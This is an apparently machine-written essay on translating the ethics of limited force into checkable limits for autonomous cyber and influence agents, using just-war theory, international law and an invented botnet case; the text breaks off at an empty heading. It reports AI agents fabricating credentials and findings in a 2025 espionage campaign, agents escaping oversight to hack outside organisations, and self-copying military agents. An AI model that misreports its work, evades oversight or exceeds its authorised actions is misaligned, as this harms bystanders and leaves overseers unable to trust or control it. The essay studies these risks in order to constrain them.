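# Turning the ethics of limited force into limits on autonomous cyber and influence agents

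## Limited force, autonomous agents and the problem of joining them

Limited force, also called force short of war, is coercion that a state intends to keep well below war in scale, duration and aim. Examples include a no-fly zone, a single missile strike on a weapons depot, and the sabotage of a rival's computer network. Moral philosophers have proposed tests for when a state may use limited force, and these tests assume that a person assesses the situation and decides. States are now building AI systems that can run cyber operations with little human direction, and the same technology can run influence operations. Anyone who wants such a system to comply with the tests has to state the tests in a form that someone can check.

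### War and measures short of war

In the preface to the 2006 edition of *Just and Unjust Wars*, a standard work on the morality of war, the political theorist Michael Walzer distinguished "actual warfare", typically a ground invasion or a large bombing campaign, from "measures short of war", such as no-fly zones, pinpoint air strikes and CIA operations. International law may class the smaller measures as acts of war too, but Walzer argued that it is common sense to treat them as very different, because they lack the "unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences" of a full-scale attack.

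The argument over Iraq lay behind this. Walzer had opposed the American invasion of 2003 because he thought disarming Iraq was a legitimate goal that measures short of full-scale war could almost certainly have achieved. He insisted that containing Iraq by such measures depended on force at every point. He also thought that lawyers lacked the words for such cases. Walzer (2007) repeated his old complaint about the "strange poverty in the language of international law": domestic law separates assault from armed robbery and grades murder by degrees, while international law calls all the equivalents between states aggression.

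Force short of war can kill civilians, and it is used fairly often. Aircraft policing the containment of Iraq flew about 34,000 sorties a year between 1991 and 2002, and the philosopher C. A. J. Coady points to some 300 civilian deaths. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, counted 36 limited US military operations between 1991 and June 2009.

Walzer's name for the ethics of such measures is *jus ad vim*, Latin for "right to force". Later writers have filled it out into a set of principles for resorting to limited force, though philosophers dispute whether it needs to exist separately from the principles for war. Either way the raw material is the just-war tradition, which has one set of principles for going to war (*jus ad bellum*) and another for conduct within it (*jus in bello*). The usual tests for going to war are these:

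- Just cause: the state is answering a serious wrong, in the standard case an attack on itself or on others.
- Legitimate authority: the decision comes from someone with the right to make it for the whole community.
- Right intention: the state acts for the sake of that cause and does not use it as cover for another aim.
- Last resort: the state has tried less harmful means first, or has reasonably ruled them out.
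- Proportionality: the expected harm is not excessive in relation to the good the act is meant to secure.
- Probability of success: the act has a reasonable chance of achieving its aim.

In war, discrimination requires soldiers to direct force only at legitimate targets, and proportionality applies again to each attack. *Jus ad vim* keeps versions of most of these tests and adds a probability of escalation test, which requires a low chance that an act of limited force will lead to war.

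### Cyber effects, influence and spying

A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or data, such as by wiping a server's disk or locking its administrators out for an afternoon. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a foreign audience believes or does, often with its source hidden. For example, a government might run fake local news sites abroad.

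Spying differs from cyber effects operations and influence operations in its aim. A spy copies a file and hopes the owner keeps using it without noticing. A cyber effects operation succeeds only if something stops working or works differently, and an influence operation succeeds only if people think or act differently. States spy on each other all the time and seldom treat it as force.

In practice, collecting data and disrupting a system are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Getting into a network takes much the same work whether the intruder means to copy the data or erase it. A state can also break in during peacetime and keep the access ready for a crisis, and a victim who finds the intruder can't be sure whether it is there to spy or to prepare an attack. An autonomous agent already inside the network may need only one instruction to switch from collecting to disrupting.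 A limit therefore has to apply to what the agent does to a system, because a mission label such as "reconnaissance" is not enough.

Many operations of these kinds are sub-threshold, meaning that they stay below the level that international law treats as a "use of force" or an "armed attack". Other legal rules may still apply, such as the ban on intervening in another state's internal affairs. But the categories that lawyers developed for invasions and bombardments give little guidance about an operation that breaks nothing physical and ends within the hour, so moral tests are most needed for such operations.

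### How far autonomous agents have got

An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal without anyone approving each one, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next. An agent is usually a language model connected to tools. The model's output can run a program, open a connection or change a file, and the result goes back to the model to determine the next step.

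*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of such agents working for a state. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a group using the company's coding agent against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself, running several operations a second at its peak.

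Humans still picked the targets, and the agent needed their approval at a few points: before it went from surveying a network to breaking into it, before it used stolen credentials to go further in, and before the final choice of what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the agent works for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. These approvals did nothing for the victims; the attackers had put them there to keep control of their own operation. An approval becomes a moral limit only when the person giving it has a test to apply and enough time and information to apply it.

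Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public. The company counted this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it is just as much an obstacle to restraint, since an agent that can invent a password can also invent evidence that a server belongs to a criminal. The account is limited as evidence because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, it inferred the 80 to 90 per cent figure from the pace and pattern of activity, and the campaign was espionage, not a cyber effects operation.

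In Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe what may come next, which they call a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent". Such an agent would run a whole campaign without human supervision. It would be able to attack well-defended networks over weeks or months, and to keep itself going by finding computing power, coordinating copies of itself and avoiding detection. To qualify, it would have to at least match a sophisticated criminal gang of roughly ten experienced hackers working for several months on up to $1 million. By that standard the 2025 campaign was a forerunner, because people still chose the targets and approved the key steps.

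Early in 2026 the same researchers gave 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when these agents would become feasible. They extended a trend in which the length of cyber task that AI can complete doubles about every eight months, and cautioned that the trend might not hold. Progress on hard tests can also be abrupt. Just Security cites the security firm Irregular, which found that leading models scored near zero on its expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and about 60 per cent by late autumn. Since then agents from leading AI companies have escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Unsupervised intrusion is therefore no longer hypothetical, although breaking in once is much easier than sustaining a campaign for months.

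American policy has moved in the same direction. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, promised to adopt agentic AI quickly, in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption", which goes beyond defence. It also promised to "uproot criminal infrastructure" and did not confine responses to cyberspace. The strategy is short and does not list what an agent may not do. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that the promised action plan had not been released with it. The service's analysts also asked how anyone would identify and approve targets under the plan to have private companies disrupt hostile networks.

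US Cyber Command, which directs the American military's operations in cyberspace, raised its funding request for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*).

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The most concrete publicly known American project is ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army Cyber Command programme for agents that move through computer networks and find targets. Much of what outsiders know comes from public records that Stanciuc (2026) examined in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*. The command's technology centre and a partner organisation presented the idea to companies in Georgia in June 2026. Companies submitted 65 white papers, and five companies gave presentations in October. On 8 October the assessors picked one, whose name remains undisclosed. The partner's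 website says the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on systems cut off from the internet. One presentation slide shows software that arrives on a laptop, finds the other devices on the same network and makes copies of itself for them.

For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained a leaked question-and-answer sheet for vendors, in which the Army described the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. According to the sheet, "neutralizing" a target could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily" or deleting it. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving autonomous systems such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous".

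The slides schedule delivery of a prototype for around 23 November 2026, about six months after the start of work. The contract was not yet in place in mid-October, so the prototype probably could no longer be delivered by that date. No report of a finished prototype had appeared by early December.

"Minimal human oversight" is a requirement for a future tool and does not describe how the Army uses agents today. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said at a conference in October, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that staff watch the agents do routine tasks and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may later do unsupervised. Eubank told the same conference that the command treats each agent like a human operator, bases its guardrails on what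 people have learned about running, defending and attacking networks, and then reduces them step by step. DefenseScoop reported him as saying that no agent had yet strayed, but no outside check of that statement is public.

### From judgement words to checkable limits

Starting from human practice is sensible, but it relies on words that leave much to the reader's interpretation. So do the moral tests, which require that less harmful means be "reasonably" ruled out, that harm not be "excessive", and that force come "last".

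Walzer has always resisted the phrase "last resort" for a reason that bears directly on machines: "There is always something else to do before doing what comes last." A state can send one more diplomatic note or wait another week. An agent that applied "last" literally would never act. An agent given a list of three alternatives would act once it had tried all three, even if a fourth and better one had appeared. A human commander avoids both mistakes by knowing roughly what the rule is for. "Excessive" is difficult for a different reason, because it requires comparing things with no common unit, such as a clinic losing a day of appointments and a gang being unable to commit fraud for a month. The Army's word "neutralize" covers everything from a pause to permanent deletion, which are very different acts under any test of proportionality.

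Language models handle vague words more easily than older software did, so a designer can simply instruct an agent to act proportionately and explain itself, and its answers will often be sensible. But the designer has no way to establish beforehand that the answers will be sensible in the cases that matter, or afterwards that the explanation matches what happened. Fabricated findings like those in the 2025 campaign make the second problem hard to dismiss. Speed makes matters worse, because a misreading of "excessive" would spread through an operation about as fast as the agent works, and Eubank said that an agent can do in two days work that took a support officer six months.

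So the task is to translate tests that call for judgement into operational constraints, which are limits specific enough for a person or software to check whether the agent kept to them. Designers can put part of the checking in a permission layer, which is software outside the AI model that allows each action the agent attempts, blocks it or refers it for approval. The permission layer does not depend on the agent's judgement, but it can test only what its designers have managed to specify.

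### The botnet case

In an invented example of this difficulty, a criminal group uses 50 servers to remotely control 40,000 hijacked home routers, which together form a botnet. The 50 servers are hidden among 1,000 suspects in three countries, so only one suspect in twenty is a real target. One of the 50 also runs a clinic's booking system. A state asks an autonomous agent to disable all 50.

The case is deliberately modest. Nobody proposes to kill anyone, and few people would defend the criminals. It is also close to current policy. In August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to Reuters' *Trump signed memo to allow use of cyber tools* (2026), aims to let federal law enforcement use cyber tools against criminal organisations abroad. Yet the agent still has to tell 50 servers from 950 others, act inside three countries, and deal with the clinic.

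A constraint on the agent can take four forms. The figures below are only illustrations.

| Form | What it does | In the botnet case |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Rules an action out, whatever the expected benefit | Never disable a server that supports medical care |
| Cap | Sets a number that the agent may not exceed | Disable at most five servers an hour |
| Approval | Holds an action until a named person agrees to it | An officer confirms the evidence on each server before the agent disables it |
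| Stop condition | Ends the operation when a stated event occurs | Halt if any service outside the plan goes down |

All three limits can be checked, but each can fail to protect the clinic. The prohibition works only if the agent, or whoever prepared the target list, knows the booking system is there. The cap limits the damage done in any one hour, but the clinic's server may be among the first five. The stop condition applies only after the booking system has gone down, so it would protect a second clinic but not this one.

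Approval looks safest, but it is slow. At two to ten minutes per decision, as in Anthropic's example, an officer would need between an hour and forty minutes and a little over eight hours to review the 50 real targets. Reviewing all 1,000 suspects would take between 33 and 167 hours, and a rushed officer could still miss the booking system.

Combining the four forms covers some of these gaps, but the tests still require judgement. Somebody has to decide that five servers an hour is acceptable and fifty is not, or that a booking system counts as medical care. With an autonomous agent, that person decides before the operation starts, without having seen the server in question.

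## Choosing the moral standard

A rule-writer has to choose which moral tests to use before turning them into limits. The choice affects whether the agent in the botnet case may disable the clinic's server and whether it needs permission from the three countries. *Jus ad vim* is the natural candidate, but critics object that the older just-war principles already cover limited force, or that *jus ad vim* makes force too easy to justify.

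### The theory of limited force

In 2013 Daniel Brunstetter, a political scientist, and Megan Braun made the first systematic attempt to work out Walzer's idea, with American drone strikes much in mind. They worried that governments treated drones as something to try before war, and so never asked whether the strikes themselves were a last resort. They proposed changing what the usual tests require when the force is small.

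Just cause is wider for limited force than for war. In both, only defence of oneself or others counts, but Brunstetter and Braun read "defence" broadly enough to cover a response to a terrorist bombing, an attack on an embassy or the kidnapping of citizens, even when the wrong is too small to justify a war.

The last-resort requirement becomes less strict. A state must still try some non-violent measures, starting with police-style ones such as gathering intelligence, freezing a group's assets and working with the local government. It may use force if the threat is imminent and such measures cannot deal with it. Brunstetter and Braun also treat limited force as an alternative to war rather than a step towards it, so the failure of a no-fly zone does not by itself give a state the right to invade.

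Discrimination is stricter for limited force than for war. In war, a grave enough wrong can excuse some unintended civilian deaths, and Walzer allows a state in a "supreme emergency" to override the protection of civilians altogether. Limited force is a response to smaller wrongs, so Brunstetter and Braun allow less unintended harm and no emergency exception. The aims are also smaller. A state may stop a specific threat while doing as little damage as possible. Brunstetter and Braun want to prevent the kind of drift that happened in Libya in 2011, when NATO set out to protect civilians with a no-fly zone and ended up pursuing regime change.

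Brunstetter and Braun add a test for the probability of escalation. They wrote in Ethics & International Affairs (2013) that limited strikes with a high probability of escalating are unjustifiable even when the state has a just cause. The state must also repeat the assessment as events unfold. They would ordinarily require approval from the UN Security Council, with exceptions for hard cases and for flaws in the Council's decision-making.

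Brunstetter and Braun accept more reasons for using force only because they restrict how much of it a state may use, and at what risk. A rule-writer who adopted their broad account of just cause without their strict requirement of discrimination would have a standard that neither of them defends.

Brunstetter (2021), introducing the book *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force*, explains that the later version of the theory starts from what limited force can achieve. A state cannot seriously expect a decisive victory from a no-fly zone or a few drones, and the most it can hope for is a "truncated victory". Christian Braun (2022), in *But Is It Good Enough?*, describes two ways to pursue one, either containing an urgent threat or combining force with diplomacy to restore a modest degree of order. (Christian Braun and Megan Braun are different authors.) The rest of the theory depends on two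 maxims, a presumption against escalation and a "predisposition towards maximal restraint".

The book also develops the Rubicon assessment from *Wading Knee-Deep into the Rubicon* (Brunstetter 2020). Unlike last resort, which concerns whether to use force at all, the assessment concerns whether the right level of force is war or something smaller.

Two of the book's changes would directly alter an agent's limits. In war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters anywhere in the war zone at any time. According to Finlay's (2023) review of *Just and Unjust Uses of Limited Force*, Brunstetter would let a state using limited force attack fighters only while they pose an active threat. The book also changes the exception to the escalation test. The 2013 theory left room for limited force against weapons of mass destruction even if failure would mean war, but the book's chapter *The Probability of Escalation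 Principle* confines the exception to humanitarian intervention.

### Frowe's objection

The philosopher Helen Frowe argues in *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim* (2016) that limited force needs no separate moral standard, because the traditional just war principles, properly understood, already permit and restrict it correctly.

Escalation is the clearest example. Ordinary proportionality counts all the relevant harms, including a war that might follow from a strike. The total is the direct harm plus the probability of war multiplied by the harm of war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike does 10 units of harm directly and carries a 2 per cent chance of a war that would do 10,000. The risk of war adds 200 units, so the good the strike achieves has to justify 210 units of harm, not just 10. An official who forgot the risk of war would be applying proportionality badly, and correcting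 that mistake would not require a new principle.

In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka (2014) also treats the probability of success as part of proportionality. If a war has little chance of achieving anything, its destruction is out of proportion to its expected benefits. But Hurka keeps last resort separate, as a test of necessity, because a war can do more good than harm and still be wrong if less destructive means would have achieved the same good.

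Frowe also rejects the idea that the tests for going to war apply only once, at the start. Brunstetter and Braun had thought those tests badly suited to an intervention like the one in Libya, which may begin justly and then go wrong. For Frowe, a war becomes unjust when it becomes disproportionate to its just cause, whatever anyone concluded at the start. And she denies that precise weapons are more discriminating, because discrimination concerns whom the attacker aims at, while the number of bystanders killed is a matter of proportionality.

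In *Jus ad Vim: A Rejoinder to Helen Frowe*, Brunstetter (2016) traced his disagreement with Frowe to two views of war. He took Frowe to be a revisionist, who holds that war gives fighters no special moral privileges and judges killing in war by the rights and responsibilities of individuals. He started instead from how states argue in practice. States use one set of rules for policing and another for war, and drone strikes fall in a gray area between the two.

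In an answer published alongside the rejoinder, Frowe wrote that she had never mentioned revisionism and that her arguments also worked on traditional principles. She also accused Brunstetter of confusing law with morality, arguing that moral principles cover the area between policing and war even if legal frameworks neglect it.

Frowe has the better logical case, since ordinary proportionality does not exclude escalation. But the two theories still produce different rules. If the strike in the example would achieve 300 units of good, ordinary proportionality can allow it. A rule-writer following *jus ad vim* might cap the probability of war at 1 per cent, which would rule out the strike however much good it would do, or at least require it to be judged as an act of war. A cap will sometimes forbid an act that would have done more good than harm, but a reviewer can check compliance without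 estimating how bad a war would be, which is probably the least reliable figure in the calculation.

Counting harms also leaves out the question of who may authorize force. *Jus Ad Vim: Military Institutions and Legitimate Authority* faults both Brunstetter, for extending the theory to non-military actors, and Frowe, for ignoring the requirement that the proper political authority approve military force. This question has become pressing now that the American government plans to have private companies disrupt hostile networks. *The Ethics of Small Scale Conflict without Arms* (2023) compares a cyber-attack for private gain to piracy and asks whether the same act becomes legitimate when an agent of the state commits it, which no estimate of the damage could settle.

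### Reluctance, strong states and endless force

Coady also opposes a separate theory, but because he fears that a more permissive one would weaken governments' reluctance to use force. He thinks any turn to political violence, at whatever scale, has to show "genuine reluctance", though he agrees that a state should be more reluctant to invade a country than to send a small unit to do a minor job. Part of a government's reluctance comes from the danger to its own people. Drones removed much of that danger, and an autonomous agent removes most of the labour as well. Since software can't be made reluctant, a rule-writer can instead require evidence that somebody tried the alternatives.

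A related complaint is that the theory favours strong states. The essay *Is There a Right to Use Military Force Below the Threshold of War?* suggests that *jus ad vim* fitted the balance of power of the 2000s, when few states had armed drones, and so looked like a "right of the strong". The escalation test can make this worse, because a weak country is less able to retaliate, so an attack on it carries less risk of war and passes the test more easily. In the botnet case, an agent that ranked the three countries by their ability to hit back would start with the weakest. An agent should therefore never treat a low risk of escalation as a reason to act, although it does remove one objection.

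The same essay argues that "escalation" is undefined and that "maximal restraint" literally means using no violence. The objection to "maximal restraint" is fair, because nobody can check whether restraint was maximal without a number or a comparison. The objection to "escalation" is too strong, because Brunstetter and Braun define it as a rise in hostilities to the level of war, and the 2021 book distinguishes five types, including regional escalation and retaliation. But their definition doesn't cover a criminal group that attacks a hospital in response to losing its servers, which would be serious but not a war.

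The most troubling criticism is that limited force may never end. Christian Braun calls the historian Samuel Moyn's book *Humane* arguably the most powerful critique of limited force so far, although the book is not about *jus ad vim*. Moyn warns that force which seems humane is "especially apt to endure in time and spread in space". President Obama required near-certainty that a drone strike would not kill or injure any civilian, a stricter rule than the law of war. In Moyn's view, this rule helped to cover an expansion of American military action around the world, and many critics stopped asking whether the war should continue.

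A truncated victory inherently has this problem, because both the opponent and the means of striking again survive. The botnet group could rent 50 new servers within a week, and an agent with a standing order would take those down too, and the next 50, with almost no effort. Better targeting doesn't prevent this, but a rule-writer can at least make the permission expire, so that somebody has to justify the second operation as they did the first.

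Christian Braun has tried to reconcile the two camps. In the 2022 essay he accepts limited force as a legitimate tool but asks states to put more effort into what comes before and after it, such as mediation, demobilisation and rebuilding. In his 2023 book he looks for a "third way" between Brunstetter and Frowe by testing moral norms, drawn largely from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, against historical cases. Caleb Miller, an American military chaplain, reads Braun as neither giving limited force a separate moral framework nor reducing it to law enforcement.

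The synthesis is weakest on pre-emptive killing, where an agent would most need a rule. Braun defends some pre-emptive killings and says there should be a "calculus" for how imminent the threat must be and how many bystanders may be at risk. The historian Rory Cox (2024), in a review of *Limited Force and the Fight for the Just War Tradition*, objects that Braun leaves the calculus to policymakers and relies on their prudence. Relying on prudence is optimistic even for human leaders, and an autonomous agent may act when no prudent leader is present.

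Braun also allows force as retribution, and Brunstetter suggests framing some limited force as punishment where it has failed to restore the rule of law. Retribution would be a bad aim to give an agent because nothing observable shows when a gang has suffered enough, whereas anyone can see when a server has stopped controlling the botnet.

### Whether hacking is force at all

Most of this argument is about missiles and drones, and disabling a server usually kills nobody. Some philosophers conclude that cyberattacks involve no armed force, because they disrupt rather than destroy. Lewis (2020) reports in *Just Short of Cyberwar* that most writers disagree and accept that a cyber operation can be a use of force. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Lewis cites a report that the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international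 law applies to cyber operations, agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

Much of what an agent might do is milder than Stuxnet. In *Just & Unjust War, Uses of Force & Coercion*, Fidler (2016) distinguishes force short of war from coercion short of force. Locking administrators out for an afternoon looks like coercion short of force. Fidler also notes that states have both political and ethical incentives to prefer cyber tools, which is close to Moyn's worry about drones.

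Four models are available for operations like these. The first treats them as *limited war*. Its strongest defence is *Reliable old wineskins* (Barrett, 2015), which argues that the traditional criteria can give all the ethical guidance military cyber operations need. The model suits sabotage of a hostile state's weapons programme but is less suited to operations against criminals, especially when their servers are in countries with which nobody is in conflict.

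Under the *law enforcement* model, the targets are suspects, and the police must protect the people nearby as members of the public. Officers need legal authority and evidence about the particular suspect, and they may use serious force only against an immediate danger. Brunstetter thinks this model is too weak for places where a government has lost control of its territory, and he gives such places as the reason for having a theory of limited force. But taking over a server seldom needs more force than the police could lawfully use. The usual obstacle is getting another government to agree.

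*Espionage* is the most permissive model, since states widely tolerate spying. The handbook *Cyber Warfare Ethics* (2021) compares cyber-attacks to sabotage, espionage and surveillance, according to The Cove's *Book Review Cyber Warfare Ethics*. But Michael Skerker, one of the handbook's editors, insists that a foreign agent who reads someone's diary violates that person's rights, whether or not the agent uses a computer. The espionage model might permit an agent to survey the 1,000 suspect servers, but it can't permit disabling one. For operations below the threshold of armed attack, the handbook uses the model of limited force in its chapter *Jus ad Vim: Sub-Threshold Cyber Warfare* (2021).

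The last model is *soft war*, the name that Michael Gross and Tamar Meisels gave to unarmed conflict in a 2017 collection. It groups cyber operations with economic sanctions, propaganda and boycotts. *On the Relationship Between the Ethics and the Law of War* (Barrett, 2017) distinguishes soft war from *jus ad vim* by the kind of harm that writers on each have dealt with, which is nonlethal harm for soft war and small-scale lethal harm for *jus ad vim*. The botnet operation belongs to soft war by that measure.

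Soft war has a serious drawback as a source of limits. Sanctions and boycotts commonly hurt civilians, so anyone who treats hacking as a kind of sanction will find civilian targets easier to justify. Barrett's article goes some way in this direction by allowing a state that answers sublethal harm to punish in order to deter and reform, and to target "indirect participants" such as financial supporters. In the botnet case, these could include a company that knowingly rents servers to the gang. Because the harm it does is small, soft war can loosen the requirement of discrimination, which *jus ad vim* tightens when the wrong being answered is small. A rule-writer who mixes the two without noticing could end up permitting action for a wide range of causes against a wide range of targets.

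Barrett guards against some of this. He wants extraordinary care in identifying who is liable, and he uses criminal law and tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to decide which responses are justified. In 2015 he had found the just-war criteria sufficient for military cyber operations, but two years later he turned to domestic law for the sublethal cases. He also sides with a minority of the *Tallinn Manual* experts, who thought the law already forbids deleting extremely valuable civilian data. Most of the experts thought the law should forbid this but did not yet. Under the minority's view, an agent could do serious wrong by wiping records even if it broke no machine.

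### The botnet case under three standards

The table applies *jus ad vim*, ordinary just-war principles and law-enforcement standards to the botnet case, which the theorists did not discuss. As before, the 2 per cent risk and 1 per cent cap are illustrations.

| Question | *Jus ad vim* | Ordinary just-war principles | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is large-scale fraud a good enough cause? | Doubtful | Not for war; perhaps for a response this small | Yes |
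| Who has to agree? | Ordinarily the UN Security Council | The acting state's legitimate authority | A court and each host country |
| May the agent disable a dormant backup server? | No, not until the group uses it | Yes, if doing so is necessary and proportionate | Only if the court order covers it |
| What happens to the clinic's server? | The agent leaves it running | The agent may disable it if the harm is not excessive | Officers protect the bookings first |
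| What if there is a 2 per cent risk of war with a host country? | The agent stops, because the risk is above the cap | Officials weigh the risk against the benefit | Consent should remove most of the risk |
| When does the operation end? | When the specific threat stops | When the cause is met or the harm becomes disproportionate | When the order has been carried out or expires |

*Jus ad vim* is less permissive on fraud than some readers may expect. Brunstetter and Braun widen just cause, but their examples are bombings, kidnappings and threats of mass killing, which are more serious than a gang stealing money. On a traditional reading of just-war theory, the fraud is no cause for war either. Frowe's approach is more permissive, because she thinks it matters little whether an act counts as war, and a small wrong may justify a small harm.

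Applying Brunstetter's rule about active threats to a dormant server relies on an analogy, because the rule concerns people who might be killed and a server has no right to life. Part of the reason for the rule still applies, since a server the gang is not using does no harm at present and may be doing something useful for somebody else. A rule-writer could reasonably relax this limit for servers that only the gang uses. Relaxing it for the clinic's server is harder to justify, because the people who would lose appointments have done nothing wrong.

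A rule-writer can draft several limits before philosophers settle their dispute, because these limits apply whichever standard is chosen. The agent needs evidence about each server before acting, since most of the suspected servers do not belong to the group. It has to use the least harmful method that works, so a temporary shutdown comes before wiping a disk. It also has to stop when the facts change. Frowe and Brunstetter agree on this last limit but disagree about which principle supports it.

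The limits that do change concern consent, the clinic and the treatment of escalation, and for these the choice of standard should depend on the country. Brunstetter's case for limited force depends on ordinary policing having failed. Where the local police can and will seize the servers, his theory gives another state no reason to send an agent. The American memorandum of August 2026 gives the job to federal law enforcement, but an operation inside another country without its consent lacks the authority that makes policing legitimate, whichever agency runs it. Suppose the police in two of the three countries will act, and the third government has lost control of the region where the servers are. The agent should then be allowed to disable anything only in the third country, and the police in the other two should get the evidence it has collected.

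## Fixing what an agent may never do

Prohibitions are the easiest limits to write, because international law and the norms that governments have agreed to at the United Nations already contain many of them. An agent can also follow a prohibition without weighing harms against benefits. If hospitals are off limits, the agent does not need to estimate how much fraud it could prevent by disabling one. But the law is clearest about the most destructive operations. An agent sent against a botnet would mostly take minor actions, and governments disagree about whether those are lawful.

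### The legal thresholds

International lawyers sort one state's hostile acts against another into four levels of seriousness, which determine how the injured state may respond. If the act falls short of an armed attack, the injured state's main remedy is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that it may commit to make the other state stop breaking the law.

| Level | What an operation has to do to reach it | What the injured state may do |
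|---|---|---|
| Breach of sovereignty | Cause damage or loss of function on another state's territory, or do something there that only its government may do | Take countermeasures, if sovereignty is a binding rule |
| Prohibited intervention | Coerce a state over something it has a right to decide for itself | Take countermeasures |
| Use of force | Have effects comparable to those of a conventional use of force | Take countermeasures that involve no force; in the American view, also act in self-defence |
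| Armed attack | Have effects as grave as those of the worst uses of force, such as many deaths | Use force in self-defence, subject to a separate legal test of proportionality |

The UN Charter of 1945 prohibits the use of force and preserves each state's right to defend itself against an armed attack, but it defines neither "use of force" nor "armed attack". In 1986, the International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. The United States holds instead that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

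The *Tallinn Manual* is the fullest attempt to apply these thresholds to computers. Legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, and its second edition appeared in 2017. It binds nobody. Its authors treat a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. They list eight factors that governments are likely to consider:

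- Severity: how much the operation injures people or damages property.
- Immediacy: how soon the consequences appear.
- Directness: how short the chain is from the operation to its consequences.
- Invasiveness: how far the operation intrudes into systems that the target state has secured.
- Measurability: how easily someone can put a figure on the effects.
- Military character: how closely the operation is tied to military activity.
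- State involvement: how closely a state is tied to the operation.
- Presumptive legality: whether the law generally permits acts of this kind, as it does spying and economic pressure.

An agent could not decide whether an operation is a use of force by counting how many of these factors it meets. In the botnet case, the effect of disabling the servers is immediate, direct and easy to count, and a state is wholly responsible. The operation therefore meets four of the eight factors, but hardly any government would call it a use of force, because it injures nobody and breaks nothing. Severity matters far more than the other factors. The experts set no weights or threshold because they were trying to predict how governments would judge an incident.

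Governments also disagree about what counts as severe. France and the Netherlands both said in 2019 that an operation could be a use of force without doing physical damage, and the Dutch government had very serious financial harm in mind. If that is right, a prohibition on using force has to cover more than physical damage.

### Disagreement about sovereignty

The lowest threshold matters most for the botnet case and is the least settled. Britain has held since 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle and that no separate rule forbids a cyber operation that falls short of intervention. France treats any effect that another state produces on French territory by digital means as a breach of sovereignty. Germany accepts that sovereignty is a rule but exempts negligible effects. The African Union's common position of 2024 has no such exemption, so under it a state can break the law merely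 by entering a system without permission.

Under the African Union's view, the agent might act unlawfully while it was still working out which of the 1,000 suspect servers belonged to the gang. Under the British view, it could probably disable all 50 without breaching any rule on sovereignty. Most governments have not published a view. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts only 37 states that have, and the UN has 193 members.

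The *Tallinn Manual* gives an example very close to the botnet case, in which police in one state take over a botnet's control servers in another state to gather evidence, without that state's consent. The experts considered this a breach of sovereignty even if it damaged nothing, because enforcing the law in a territory is its own government's job. So calling an operation law enforcement does not make it more acceptable abroad, and may make it less acceptable.

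The rule against intervention is less of an obstacle because a breach requires coercion, and shutting down a gang's server does not obviously force the host government to do anything. The rule matters more for propaganda aimed at another country's elections.

Rule-writers can't settle these disputes, but they can work around them by requiring a government lawyer to enter each country in a table before the operation. The entry records whether the country has consented and, if not, what it has published about sovereignty and who has accepted the legal risk. The agent may not act in a country with no entry. This rule is stricter than the British view requires and will slow some operations that Britain would consider lawful. But without it, the agent would have to interpret a government's silence, which it is badly placed to do.

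### Countermeasures

A state that has suffered a wrong has more room to act, because it may take countermeasures. The conditions for these are usually taken from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Another state must first have broken an obligation it owed to the injured state. The injured state must call on the other state to stop, and must normally announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it may skip the announcement and offer when its rights need urgent protection. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible, and it must end when the other state complies. It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must aim to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it.

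Some of these conditions suit an agent well. Software can check that an official sent the notice and that the agent saved a working copy of the server before switching it off. "Neutralize" could mean a temporary shutdown or wiping a disk, and a preference for reversible measures favours the shutdown.

The first condition rules out the botnet case as it stands, because countermeasures are available only against states and a criminal gang is not a state. The acting government would have to show that the host country had itself acted unlawfully, perhaps by knowingly letting the gang operate. States also disagree about whether they have a binding duty to prevent that. A government can also plead necessity, which does not require another state to have acted unlawfully. But the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and ordinary fraud is unlikely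 to meet that test.

States disagree even about the procedural conditions for countermeasures. Britain says a state need not always give notice before responding to a covert intrusion. Estonia has said that friendly states may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, but France has rejected this. An agent should therefore never decide for itself that its action is a countermeasure. That decision depends on who committed the original wrong and what the law required of them, and a government has to answer for a mistake about either.

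### Protected targets in the UN norms

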